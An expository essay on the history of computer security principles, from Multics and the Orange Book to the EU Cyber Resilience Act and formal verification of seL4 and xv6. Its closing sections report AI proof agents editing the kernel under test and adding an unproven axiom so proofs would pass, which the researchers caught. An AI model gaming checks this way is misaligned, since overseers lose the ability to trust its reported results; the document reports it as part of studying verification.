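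Some of Schneier's readers thought the sample was too small to support the claim. Honeywell had counted about 80 Multics sites, most of them out of reach of the amateur attackers who later became common on the internet. Another reader doubted that Multics had ever run internet software, where many later flaws appeared. Former Multics developers replied that it had. One had prepared its internet connection for the network's January 1983 changeover and had run that code in a ring with fewer rights than the kernel. Still, Multics never faced anything like the attacks that Windows did, so its short list of flaws is weak evidence by itself. The explanation of why PL/I programs overflow less often is stronger, because it does not depend on how many people attacked Multics.

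Karger and Schell also compared the size of Multics with that of SELinux, a set of mandatory access controls that the NSA had developed for Linux. They put the most protected part of Multics in 1973 at about 628K bytes, and SELinux with its example policy at 1,767K bytes, not counting the Linux kernel itself. They called the numbers "quite inexact" but saw them as a warning about complexity.

Readers of the Linux news site LWN criticized the comparison in *Comments on "Multics security, thirty years later"* (2002). One asked whether sizes on such different processors meant anything. Another noted that a Multics byte had nine bits rather than the modern eight, which raises the Multics figure to 706.5K but still leaves SELinux two and a half times as big. C. Hornig, who had worked on the Multics kernel, raised a more serious objection. He wrote that the next two rings out were "huge" and that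 Multics as a whole was much larger than a Linux kernel. If security depended on those rings as well, 628K understates how much code someone would have had to check. But the SELinux figure is also too low, probably by more, because it leaves out the Linux kernel, so the comparison shows little either way.

Jonathan Shapiro, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, accepted that Unix and Windows had lost important protections but disagreed about why Multics had failed. His *Extracting the Lessons of Multics* (2004) argued that by the time Multics reached the market in 1973, it was a perfect answer to the problems of 1964. Cheap small computers were spreading, and Multics could run only on expensive hardware built for it. Shapiro also argued that this hardware was unnecessary, because later systems had reached similar security on ordinary processors, which separate programs only into kernel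 and user. Those systems did so by splitting software into many small isolated processes. Shapiro had an interest in this conclusion, since one of them, EROS, was his own project. But if he was right, the principle worth keeping from Multics was to separate the parts of a system, and the rings were one expensive way to apply it.

### Secret designs and public ones

Because MIT let its users read the Multics source, Karger and Schell could study it for weaknesses, but they did not conclude that MIT should have hidden it. They wrote that concealing successful break-ins "does nothing to deter a sophisticated penetrator" and slows the search for a remedy. They did, however, lock their attack programs in a safe and wait for repairs before publishing. This was consistent with open design, which calls for a public mechanism but allows an unrepaired hole to be kept secret for a while.

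Ciphers offer the clearest test, because some organisations have kept theirs secret and others have published them. The mobile phone industry kept the ciphers of the GSM network secret until Marc Briceno recovered them from an ordinary phone in 1999. Other researchers broke the weaker cipher the same month. MIFARE Classic, a contactless card used on public transport in London and the Netherlands, also relied on a secret cipher, which researchers reconstructed, one team by photographing the chip under a microscope. In 2008 a Dutch group showed how to recover a card's key in seconds, and the manufacturer went to court to stop them publishing and lost. In 2023 the Dutch firm Midnight Blue revealed that one of the secret ciphers in TETRA, a radio system used by police forces and utilities, reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That cipher had been in use for more than twenty years, and a computer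 testing a million keys a second could try every 32-bit key in about 72 minutes.

Publicly reviewed designs seem to have a better record. The US government chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) through an open competition in which rival teams attacked one another's designs, and in its first twenty years as a standard nobody published a practical attack on the cipher itself. Public review also catches failures early. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for a new encryption standard, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. SIKE had been public for years, but the government had not yet adopted it.

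Researchers are more likely to publish on a secret cipher when they have broken it, so failures are over-represented. One counterexample is Skipjack, a cipher the NSA designed in secret and released in 1998. Outside experts broke versions of it with fewer steps but never the full version. Unlike a maker of transport cards, the NSA had many skilled people to review the design internally. Secrecy seems to do the most harm when it replaces review.

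Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will examine it closely, as the Multics trapdoor had already shown.

### What became of work factor

Saltzer and Schroeder thought the work factor useful mainly where an attacker has to try every possibility, which is the case with ciphers. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government published in the 1970s, had 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. The shortest AES key is 72 bits longer, so the same machine would need about 120 billion billion years to try every one. A designer can add that margin with little effort, and it holds unless someone finds a mathematical shortcut.

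AI systems have made programming errors easier to find. The security company AISLE used its AI system to find all twelve flaws announced in January 2026 by the maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. In April the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated tests had run five million times.

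Anthropic's researchers distinguished in that report between defences that present a hard barrier and defences that only make an attack tedious. They expected the second kind to lose much of its value, because tedium deters a program that can work all night much less than it deters a person. On Linux, the model combined several small flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of a machine. It also found flaws in the kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after thousands of attempts it had not used any of them to break in, because other defences blocked it.

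It can be hard to tell in advance whether a defence will block an attack or only make it more work. Refusing to execute data, as Multics did, looked like a hard barrier until attackers learned to string together pieces of code already in the program. It still blocks the simplest attacks, but only adds work for the newer ones. Checking the length of every string, or having the processor check every address that a program passes to the kernel, prevents the mistake itself and leaves the attacker with less to work around. Patching known holes helps least, as Anderson's panel concluded in 1972.

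Anthropic also reported that about a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have identified that run beforehand, and the cost of finding the next flaw in the same code can still only be guessed.

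## Government buying rules: the Orange Book and its successors

Anderson's panel had expected suppliers to build to government specifications, but by the end of the 1970s the Pentagon had a different plan. Steve Walker, who moved from ARPA to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, wanted computer companies to build secure products for all their customers and the government to rate those products. Lipner could not establish exactly when or why the strategy changed. Manufacturers disliked the new plan less than the old one, presumably because ratings interfered less with their designs.

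In 1981 the Defense Department opened a computer security centre inside the NSA, with Roger Schell as its deputy director. In August 1983 the centre published its rating scheme, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The drafts had other colours, and Marvin Schaefer, one of the scheme's architects, remembers one as a sickly olive green in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*.

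### Seven classes

The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book, sorts systems into seven classes. Each class from C1 upwards keeps the requirements of the one below and adds more. In December 1985 the department reissued it as a standard that all its branches had to use when judging the security of computers for classified or sensitive data.

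The last column of this table comes from Lipner's count of completed evaluations.

| Class | Name | What it adds | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal Protection | Nothing; for systems that fail the other classes | not counted |
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | Users log in and control who shares their files | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | Control down to a single user, an audit log, no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
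| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | Security labels and mandatory access control | 28 |
| B2 | Structured Protection | Labels on everything programs can reach, least privilege inside the trusted computing base | 6 |
| B3 | Security Domains | A trusted computing base that qualifies as a reference monitor | 5 |
| A1 | Verified Design | The features of B3, with formal proofs about the design | 4 |

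At B1 and above, every file carries a label such as Secret, and every user has a clearance. A program may read a file only if it is running at the file's level or higher, and it may write to a file only if it is running at the file's level or lower. The second rule prevents the borrowed sorting program that worried Saltzer and Schroeder, when run on Secret data, from copying that data into an unclassified file, whatever its author intended. These rules come from a mathematical model by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE.

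### Where the 1975 principles appear

The Orange Book requires two of the 1975 principles, least privilege and economy of mechanism, only near the top of its scale. B2 is the first class to require that the parts of the trusted computing base follow "the principle of least privilege". B3 adds economy of mechanism, requiring designers to put significant effort into "minimizing the complexity" of the trusted computing base and to remove anything that protection does not need.

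The Orange Book introduces complete mediation in stages. At C1, C2 and B1, protection may cover only "a defined subset" of the system's contents, so a manufacturer could leave some things unchecked. B2 extends the mandatory rules to everything that programs outside the trusted computing base can reach, directly or indirectly. B3 states the full requirement, that the trusted computing base must mediate every access.

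In Lipner's table, 61 of the 76 evaluations were for classes that required none of the three. A C2 certificate meant that evaluators had checked a product's passwords, file permissions and log. It did not mean that the code behind those features was small, or that its parts had only the rights they needed.

The Orange Book's support for fail-safe defaults was also weak. Its C2 class requires protection of files "either by explicit user action or by default", so a system could leave every new file open to everyone as long as owners could close it.

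The Orange Book gave much more weight to compromise recording, one of the two principles that Saltzer and Schroeder had doubted. It requires an audit log from C2 upwards, and at B3 the system must also alert an administrator when suspicious events accumulate. The 1985 edition adds that, if the events continue, the system must take the least disruptive action that will stop them. The system must also protect the log from tampering, but that protection fails in a takeover like Karger and Schell's.

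Two of the other principles appear in narrower forms. B2 requires manufacturers to search for covert channels, which are hidden ways of signalling through shared resources and one of the dangers behind least common mechanism. Under the glossary's definition, penetration testers may have the design documents and source code, which is in keeping with open design, but manufacturers don't have to publish them. The closest requirement to psychological acceptability is a user's guide.

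The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, lists 38 references, including the Anderson and Ware reports but not Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial. Anderson, Weissman, Schell and Daniel Edwards appear in its acknowledgements, so the ideas could easily have reached it through them rather than through the tutorial. The Orange Book shows that a buyer adopted several of the principles, but it is poor evidence that the 1975 list was the reason.

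### RACF and the leftover data

In May 1982 the first public draft and a talk by Schell gave examples of systems that might fit each class. For C2 they named RACF, an IBM product that added access controls to the company's mainframe operating system, along with two competitors. Two years later RACF finished its evaluation and received only a C1.

No available document explains why, but Lipner reports that people at the time attributed it to a C2 requirement called object reuse. When a user deletes a file, an operating system usually marks the space as free but leaves the contents in place. If the system gives that space to another user's file, that user may be able to read the old contents. C2 requires the system to prevent this.

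The simplest method is to overwrite the old contents, which makes the disk do extra work whenever someone deletes or creates a file. IBM's engineers thought this would slow customers' machines too much, but ACF2, a competing product, included the control and passed at C2 at about the same time.

The comparison between RACF and ACF2 is unusually close because both did the same job on the same operating system. It shows that a commercial product could include the control, but not that IBM was wrong about how much it would slow the system, because Lipner gives no speed measurements for either product. Later operating systems met the rule with less overhead than the method IBM's engineers were considering, by tracking how much of a file its new owner has written and returning zeros for the rest.

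The episode also shows that a rating scheme lets a manufacturer leave out a control and accept a lower class. IBM could do this and go on selling RACF, as it still does.

### Arguing with the evaluators

RACF's problem could at least be seen in the Orange Book's text, but other manufacturers ran into requirements they had not known were there. People who had worked together for a decade wrote the book in their own shorthand, and evaluators who had not written it had to apply it. The 1982 examples would have helped, but later drafts left them out.

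C2 required control over "named objects", for example, and the two sides disagreed about whether these included the channels that programs use to send each other messages. They also argued over how strictly to apply login and auditing to operators who worked in the machine room and could pick up the printouts anyway. The NSA's centre ran an online forum for such questions on a Multics machine, and the forum gathered more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. An entry from March 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security."

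The Orange Book required little design documentation for classes C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on more because they could not otherwise understand the products well enough to judge them. Manufacturers hired people to write it. According to Lipner, these documents served to satisfy the evaluators and did not guide the engineers who built the products.

One manufacturer had put its entire trusted computing base on a dedicated small computer that ran no outside software. The evaluators decided that a separate machine used only for administration still had to have an isolated trusted computing base, although no untrusted user or program could reach it. Lipner heard this from a former employee of the manufacturer, and the evaluators may have remembered it differently.

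### "C2 by '92"

The Orange Book was meant to lead manufacturers to pass at C2 quickly, move on to B1, which the centre's staff called "mandatory access control training wheels", and then build for the higher classes. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above: Multics and SCOMP, the small Honeywell computer that had survived from Project Guardian. A secure network product had also reached B2. Twelve C2 evaluations had been completed, some of them for new versions of the same product.

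The centre lowered its target to C2. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Lipner thinks the table suggests that the policy worked. Most manufacturers put their standard operating system through a C2 evaluation, so a government office would have struggled to buy one that had not passed.

The timing of evaluations fits the slogan only loosely. The yearly totals imply that no product passed at C2 in 1991, only two did in 1992, and six did in 1994, the busiest year. Manufacturers need time to prepare, so a late response is still consistent with the policy. But evaluations at B1, which the policy did not require, rose from 4 by the end of 1990 to 28 by 1998, while those at C2 rose from 12 to 32. Repeat evaluations inflate both counts, and Lipner warns that they exaggerate the rise at B1. Companies must have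 had some reason besides the C2 rule to seek evaluation.

The counts for the top classes can also give a false impression of growth. Twelve of the fifteen evaluations at B2 or above came after 1990, but several were for new versions of SCOMP and of one other system, and Lipner writes that nobody was starting new projects at that level.

### Why so few people wanted the higher classes

Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer manufacturers, spent years working on a security kernel for its VAX machines, aiming for class A1. It cancelled the evaluation in 1990 because it thought the market was too small. No major manufacturer tried for the high classes again. IBM had built a B2 version of Xenix, a kind of Unix for personal computers, in the mid-1980s, but gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a consulting company Walker had founded, instead of continuing to market it.

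Part of the trouble was the mandatory rules themselves. People had complained about a similar problem on ADEPT-50, the ARPA prototype. The system gave each new file the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session. It also limited access to people who were allowed to use all of those files, so the list of people with access tended to shrink to one. Schaefer, who travelled to the Pentagon almost every week to help users there, recalls that they often saved a file and then could not open it again.

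The Naval Research Laboratory ran into the same problem in its Military Message Experiment, where a mail system built on the Bell–LaPadula rules proved almost unusable, and hard to use securely. The rules forbid writing to a lower classification level, so an officer working at the Secret level can't send an unclassified reply, even to confirm the time of a meeting. Designers got around this by exempting certain "trusted" programs from the rules. Nobody could work without these exemptions, but they meant that the mathematical guarantee no longer covered the whole system.

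This is a failure of psychological acceptability, caused by a rule that worked as designed. The rule suited the Pentagon data centre, where analysts worked for long periods at one level and where informal reports suggest that mandatory controls were useful. It did not suit mail, which mixes levels all day. The Orange Book also expected companies outside the government to want mandatory controls, but by 1990 it was clear that they did not.

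### The Common Criteria

The NSA's centre evaluated only American products, so European governments set up their own schemes. A company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic then had to pay for two evaluations. In 1999 the countries agreed on a joint scheme, the Common Criteria. By 2015, when Lipner wrote, seventeen countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

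In its first years the scheme worked much like the Orange Book, with long design documents and frequent rulings on what the text meant. In the late 1990s a new industry of researchers began publishing security holes in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better than the rest. By 2005 some national bodies doubted that the process was effective. They eventually concluded that the detailed examinations had brought no benefit and replaced them with narrow lists of features and tests that each one works.

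The American body, successor to the NSA's centre, went further in March 2014. It stated that broad evaluations of operating systems, which had been the Orange Book's main subject, did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and it limited them to tests of specific features.

Narrow tests cost less and are easier to repeat, but they can show a buyer only that the tested feature works. A test that a file permission works won't find a forgotten routine elsewhere in the kernel, like the one Karger and Schell used to enter Multics. After the change to narrow tests, evaluation was no longer used to enforce economy of mechanism, though lower-class evaluations had never enforced it.

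### A signature instead of an inspection

The next American attempt was a rule on how companies write software. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the rule to the SolarWinds attack, which investigators discovered in 2020. Attackers had hidden a trapdoor in an update that the company sent to its customers, many of them government agencies. Karger and Schell had tried the same kind of attack on Multics.

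In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets administrative rules for federal agencies, told them to obtain signed statements from software producers that they followed secure-development guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, an agency could also ask for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. If a producer couldn't sign, the agency had to ask OMB for more time to keep using the product. A standard form for the statement followed in March 2024.

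The new rule required much less scrutiny than the Orange Book's A1 rating had. Orange Book evaluators read a product's design and tried to break the product, whereas under the new rule a company vouched for its own methods on a form that the buyer filed.

OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026, less than two years after the form appeared. Its memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), calls the process "unproven and burdensome" and says it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set assurance rules to suit their own risks. They may continue to use the form and may require a bill of materials in their contracts.

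Some of this resembles Lipner's complaint about documents that companies wrote only for evaluators. But the replacement is just as "unproven". The memorandum gives no figures on what the forms cost or prevented, and none to suggest that separate rules for each agency will work better.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Unlike government buying rules, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since 10 December 2024, covers hardware and software sold in the EU whoever buys it, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by giving up government sales.

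Most of the duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must build security into the planning, design and maintenance of their products and deal with vulnerabilities throughout the support period. According to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, some products that are especially important for security may need an outside assessment, and products that comply will carry the CE mark already used on toys and electrical goods. Products sold before that date are exempt from these duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

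The Act's first annex is closer to the 1975 list than the American form was. Products must have a secure default configuration, keep out unauthorised users, give attackers few ways in and record security-relevant activity. A manufacturer that breaks these requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer that learns of a severe incident or an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, and a final report on an incident is due within a month.

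These duties continue even after the manufacturer has stopped supporting a product, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. They apply only to problems the manufacturer knows about, so it does not have to search its old products for others.

Much of the detail is still missing. The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on 27 July 2026, which the law firm Jones Day (2026) describes as non-binding but likely to shape how national authorities read the rules. The first European standard to support the Act came out only on 18 November. The Common Criteria may also get a new use, since the Commission planned a measure for the end of 2026 that would count certificates from the EU's version of the scheme as evidence of compliance.

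Until there are more standards, "few ways in" is about as vague as "named objects" was in 1983, and manufacturers and assessors will have to work out what it means. A company that lost an argument over what an Orange Book requirement meant got a lower security class, but under the Act it may have to take its product off the European market.

### Did the Orange Book do more harm than good?

On the whole, Lipner considers the Orange Book a failure if its aim was a good supply of highly secure systems. As of 2014, the only system from the high classes still on sale was a descendant of SCOMP. He is kinder about the lower classes, since most major manufacturers sought a C2 rating and the features it required are now common, though manufacturers might have added them anyway. He also describes years of research that led nowhere, including work on mandatory security and its formal models, excessive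 documentation, and file controls that customers never used. He concludes that the government was too small a market to change how companies built their products.

Karger and Schell took the opposite view in their 2002 retrospective. They thought engineers already knew how to build a system that could withstand a skilled attacker, but the industry had neglected the method. On this account, the high classes lacked buyers because few customers in 1990 had suffered a serious attack. The commercial internet might have changed customers' minds, but it came a few years later.

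The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether demand for high-assurance systems would have developed if the government had kept insisting on them. Lipner can point out that the Defense Department had more reason than anyone to want these systems and still bought few of them. Schell's side can answer that the "C2 by '92" policy signaled to buyers that a low class was good enough.

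Neither argument accounts for how the Orange Book bundled its requirements. A product could not earn a B2 or B3 rating for a small, carefully divided trusted computing base without also adopting military labels, which were of no use to a bank that wanted such a base. The poor sales of products in the high classes are therefore strong evidence against the labels but much weaker evidence against least privilege and economy of mechanism. Under the Common Criteria, manufacturers could choose security features and depth of evaluation more independently, but by then few companies were attempting a kernel small enough to analyse fully.

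Nearly all the witnesses took part. Lipner reviewed the Orange Book, worked for Digital in the 1980s and later created Microsoft's programme for reducing flaws in ordinary software, a competing answer to the same problem. Schell helped write the criteria and then worked for a company that sold an A1 system. Karger helped design the kernel that Digital cancelled. They know things no outsider could, but each has a reason to remember the high classes as a mistake or as a missed chance.

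### What a before-and-after comparison can show

More products passed evaluation after the "C2 by '92" policy than before it. This is the usual kind of evidence for a mandate, but it has two weaknesses. The computer market changed greatly in the same years, and there was no similar group of manufacturers outside the policy for comparison. The count also measures certificates, which manufacturers will obtain if a buyer insists on them, whether or not the products are harder to attack.

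Comparing products on sale at the same time is more informative, and in that comparison evaluated products did no better under attack than unevaluated ones. Most evaluated products had low ratings, however, so the result is weak evidence about B3 or A1 systems. Popular operating systems were also more likely both to be certified and to attract people looking for vulnerabilities, which may have skewed the comparison.

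If software gets worse after the American repeal, now that producers no longer have to sign, that would count in favour of the old rule. But the EU's reporting duties began less than eight months after the repeal, and companies that sell in Europe have to prepare for the remaining requirements by the end of 2027, which may be reason enough for them to keep up the same practices. The EU's reports will not be much help at first either, because there is no earlier count to compare them with, and a rise would partly reflect companies learning to report.

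The fairest test would compare products sold in Europe with similar ones sold only elsewhere, but few software companies make a separate version for each market.

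## Mathematical proof: small verified kernels and what they cost

To earn the Orange Book's class A1, a manufacturer had to prove properties of its design but could argue informally that the code matched it. The first proof that a general-purpose kernel's code matched its design came much later, in 2009, when a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) finished verifying seL4. The team could not have done the same for a kernel many times larger than seL4's 8,700 lines of C.

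### Why a proof needs a small kernel

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection code to be small so that people could read it closely. Size matters even more in a proof because of invariants, statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, a kernel may keep a list of programs waiting to run, in which each entry points to its neighbours, and one invariant is that these pointers agree. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) explain in *seL4* that they had to check the functions that update the list and also prove that no other function in the kernel could damage it by accident.

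Developers therefore have to check each new function against every invariant and each new invariant against every function. The work grows faster than the code unless the designers keep its parts largely independent. The seL4 proof has more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the longer of its two main stages.

### What a microkernel leaves out

An ordinary kernel such as Linux contains file systems, network code and drivers for devices such as disks and screens. A microkernel does only a few jobs, such as dividing up memory, switching between programs and passing messages between them. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs, so an attacker who takes over a driver gets only that driver's rights.

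People may still have to trust code that is moved out of the kernel. In seL4, an ordinary program decides how to allocate memory, and Klein and colleagues note that it remains part of the trusted computing base. Engineers can, however, check it separately, relying on what they have already proved about the kernel.

The design also follows other principles from 1975. The seL4 kernel lets a program use an object only if the program holds a capability for it, an unforgeable token that names the object and its permitted uses. The team's 2010 article, also titled *seL4*, cites the 1975 tutorial.

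The drawback of a microkernel is that programs need extra messages to do ordinary work. A program on Linux reads a file by calling the kernel, but on a microkernel it has to send a message to the file system, which may send another to the disk driver. In the early 1990s some researchers argued that this made microkernels inherently slow, as Heiser and Elphinstone (2016) recount. Jochen Liedtke then made messages about ten times faster in a kernel that became L4. Others ran Linux on top of L4 with a slowdown of only a few percent, and L4 kernels went into billions of mobile devices. seL4 belongs to the same family.

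### Early attempts

In the 1970s, researchers tried to prove kernels secure before they had the tools to do it. The Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), from the research institute SRI, was mainly a design, and its team never completed a substantial proof about code. Ford Aerospace used the PSOS design method for the Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS), which aimed to run Unix programs on top of a security kernel. Honeywell's SCOMP earned an A1 rating, but its proofs were also about the design. A team at UCLA tried to verify its kernel's code, and after five person-years it had finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs. Simplifying the kernel to make it provable also made it about ten times slower. The first finished proof of a kernel's code, for KIT in 1989, covered about 320 lines written for an imaginary computer.

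### How the seL4 proof works

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail and proved that each lower level agrees with the one above it. The levels differ, for example, in how they describe the part of the kernel that chooses which program runs next.

| Level | Size | How it chooses the next program |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | Pick any program that is ready to run |
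| Executable specification | 13,000 lines | Search the queues from the highest priority down and take the first program that is ready |
| C code | 8,700 lines | The same search, with arrays and pointers |

The engineers first wrote the middle level as a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. A tool translated the prototype into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. They then rewrote the prototype by hand in C, both for speed and because Haskell programs depend on runtime software that is much bigger than seL4 and would be hard to verify.

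Refinement proofs link the levels by showing that a more detailed version does only what a simpler one allows. A relation R matches each state of the C program with the states of the specification that describe the same situation. If R matches s with σ, and the C program can move from s to s′, then the specification must be able to move from σ to some σ′ that R matches with s′. If this holds for every possible step, no sequence of steps can take the C program outside the specification.

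The model lets user programs do anything with the memory they can access, so the result also holds against malicious ones. Under the proof's assumptions, no program can crash the kernel, put it in an infinite loop or overflow one of its buffers.

Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the kernel's C code before the proof work on it began in earnest. The proof work uncovered another 144, about one for every 60 lines, even though the kernel was small and experts had designed it with verification in mind. Economy of mechanism made the kernel small enough for the team to find these defects.

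### What the proof leaves out

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. It also left out the roughly 1,200 lines of code that start the machine. Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW research group behind seL4, says the verified part is 7,500 lines of C.

The team later removed most of the proof's reliance on a correct compiler. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that compares the compiled kernel with the C code, function by function. The comparison also counters much of the threat that Karger and Schell raised, because it would fail if a doctored compiler had added a trapdoor. In 2014 the tool succeeded for all the originally verified functions except those that operate the hardware directly, but only with a compiler setting that made most system calls 15%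 to 25% slower. At the normal setting it succeeded for 79% of functions.

When the team first compiled seL4 with CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, the verified kernel crashed because its build instructions relied on behavior of the usual compiler that the C standard does not guarantee.

The team has also proved that seL4 can keep one program from reading or changing another's data, but the proof doesn't cover leaks through timing, which UNSW researchers were still working on in 2026. The original proof covers a single processor core. On several cores, seL4 normally uses one lock for the whole kernel, and Guangtao Zhu of UNSW found that this can add around 50% overhead to critical operations. Zhu proposes running a separate kernel on each core instead.

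The proof does not cover programs outside the kernel. A faulty file system can still lose files, and a designer can still give a program too many capabilities.

### Cost and speed

The seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to write and about 20 to prove correct. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries, so the team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only six. The seL4 proof is 200,000 lines long, about 23 lines for every line of C.

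The 2014 account puts the whole cost at $362 per line of code, and estimates $127 for a repeat. It compares this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria. The 2009 paper gave that rule of thumb as $10,000, which the team later called an embarrassing typo, although the paper had also used it to calculate a cost of $87 million for a kernel of seL4's size. At $1,000 per line, proof is still cheaper, but by a factor of less than three. The comparison is loose, because the EAL6 figure is a rule of thumb and the seL4 figure leaves out the expense of a formal evaluation. The team thought a repeat would cost about twice as much as ordinary software with no special assurance.

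Later changes can also take a lot of work. The team added one new system call in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. But adding a faster way to reply to messages, which changed less than 5% of the code, broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

The proof slowed messages only a little. On a 532 MHz processor, a short message between two programs took 227 cycles, or about 0.43 microseconds, in the verified kernel. A commercial L4 kernel with hand-tuned assembly took 206 cycles on the same board, and the team's best unverified version took 188. These are best-case times, when the message is short and the receiver is already waiting.

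The team gave up more on interrupts, the signals devices send when they need attention. seL4 ignores interrupts for most of the time it is running, because allowing them at any moment would multiply the cases to prove. In 2014 the team could guarantee a delay of no more than 481 microseconds, and they thought they could reduce that to about 60 if they dropped verification.

### The same effort for five million lines

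A kernel of five million lines is about 575 times the size of seL4. At seL4's effort per line, the proof would take about 11,500 person-years and be 115 million lines long. At $362 a line, the kernel and its proof would cost $1.8 billion. Even at the lower rate for a repeat project, the proof would take about 3,400 person-years.

These figures are probably too low, because each function must be checked against each invariant. If a kernel 575 times as large had 575 times as many functions and 575 times as many invariants, there would be about 330,000 times as many combinations to check. At seL4's rate, that would take over six million person-years. Good separation between parts would avoid most of that work, but ordinary kernels are not built that way. Klein and colleagues call Linux too large to verify.

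### Proofs written by AI

All these estimates are for proofs written by people. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, guessed that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to write proofs like seL4's, and forecast that AI would make verification mainstream. Three months later, this still looked distant. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two reasoning models that recognised a theorem from seL4 but could not use the project's main proof command correctly, even after several rounds of error messages.

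In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that an ordinary coding agent, given a whole theorem and left to work as it liked, outperformed systems built specially for proofs. In October, *RAIN* (2026) described an agent that proved over 90% of the theorems in a project published after the agent's underlying model, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," said Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, in slides from Lean (2026), the developers of another proof checker.

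The closest comparison with seL4 is a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports that AI agents directed by the two researchers wrote a proof of its 6,657 lines in 102 days. Even if both researchers worked every day, they spent less than one person-year, which per line is about a sixteenth of the effort that seL4's proof took.

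Unlike the seL4 proof, the xv6 proof covers a file system and disk driver inside the kernel, execution on several cores at once, and the code that boots the machine. It also starts from the compiled program. But it doesn't show that one program cannot learn another's secrets, which the seL4 proof does show, except for leaks through timing. The xv6 proof is also far longer, at 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel. At these rates, a five-million-line kernel would still need about 700 person-years and 1.2 billion lines of proof.

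The agents were good at filling in proofs but bad at choosing the concepts to build them from and at planning for several cores working at once. When a goal was vague, they kept adding theorems for days without getting closer to it. The researchers' prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper. However, agents could repair the proofs within several hours of a kernel change, which should make maintenance much cheaper.

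The proof uncovered ten bugs in the xv6 kernel, one of which could let a new program run leftover instructions from an earlier one. The kernel is small and public, and students have read it for years, so the bugs are evidence that careful reading misses errors even when a design follows both economy of mechanism and open design.

Two other projects report similar savings. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software written by AI agents, estimates that the cost of this kind of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40. Hickey's *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one researcher used consumer AI subscriptions to produce a chain of verified software and a processor design in five weeks.

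### Does proof only move trust to the specification?

A proof shows that code matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Klein and colleagues accept this, but argue that the specification is much easier to get right. seL4's abstract specification is a third as long as the C code translated into the same notation, and it uses simple structures such as sets and lists. Whole classes of bugs are absent at this level of abstraction. People can also prove further facts about the specification, as the team did when it proved that seL4 protects one program's data from another.

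The reply is convincing for crashes and buffer overflows, which any reasonable specification rules out, but weaker for properties nobody thinks to write down. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, one program mixed up the order of values when deriving an encryption key and still passed every check because no specification covered the order.

AI agents add a reason to be careful, because they may alter the code or the assumptions to make a proof succeed. One agent was trying to prove that xv6 creates files correctly, which was impossible because the kernel had a bug. The agent edited the kernel so that the proof would go through. On another attempt, it added the missing step as an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. The researchers caught both attempts, the second through an automatic report that lists every axiom the final theorem depends on.

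They nearly missed another problem. Their theorem about recovering files after a power cut assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about recovery. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers had not read to the end and learned of it only when they asked whether every part of the project was finished.

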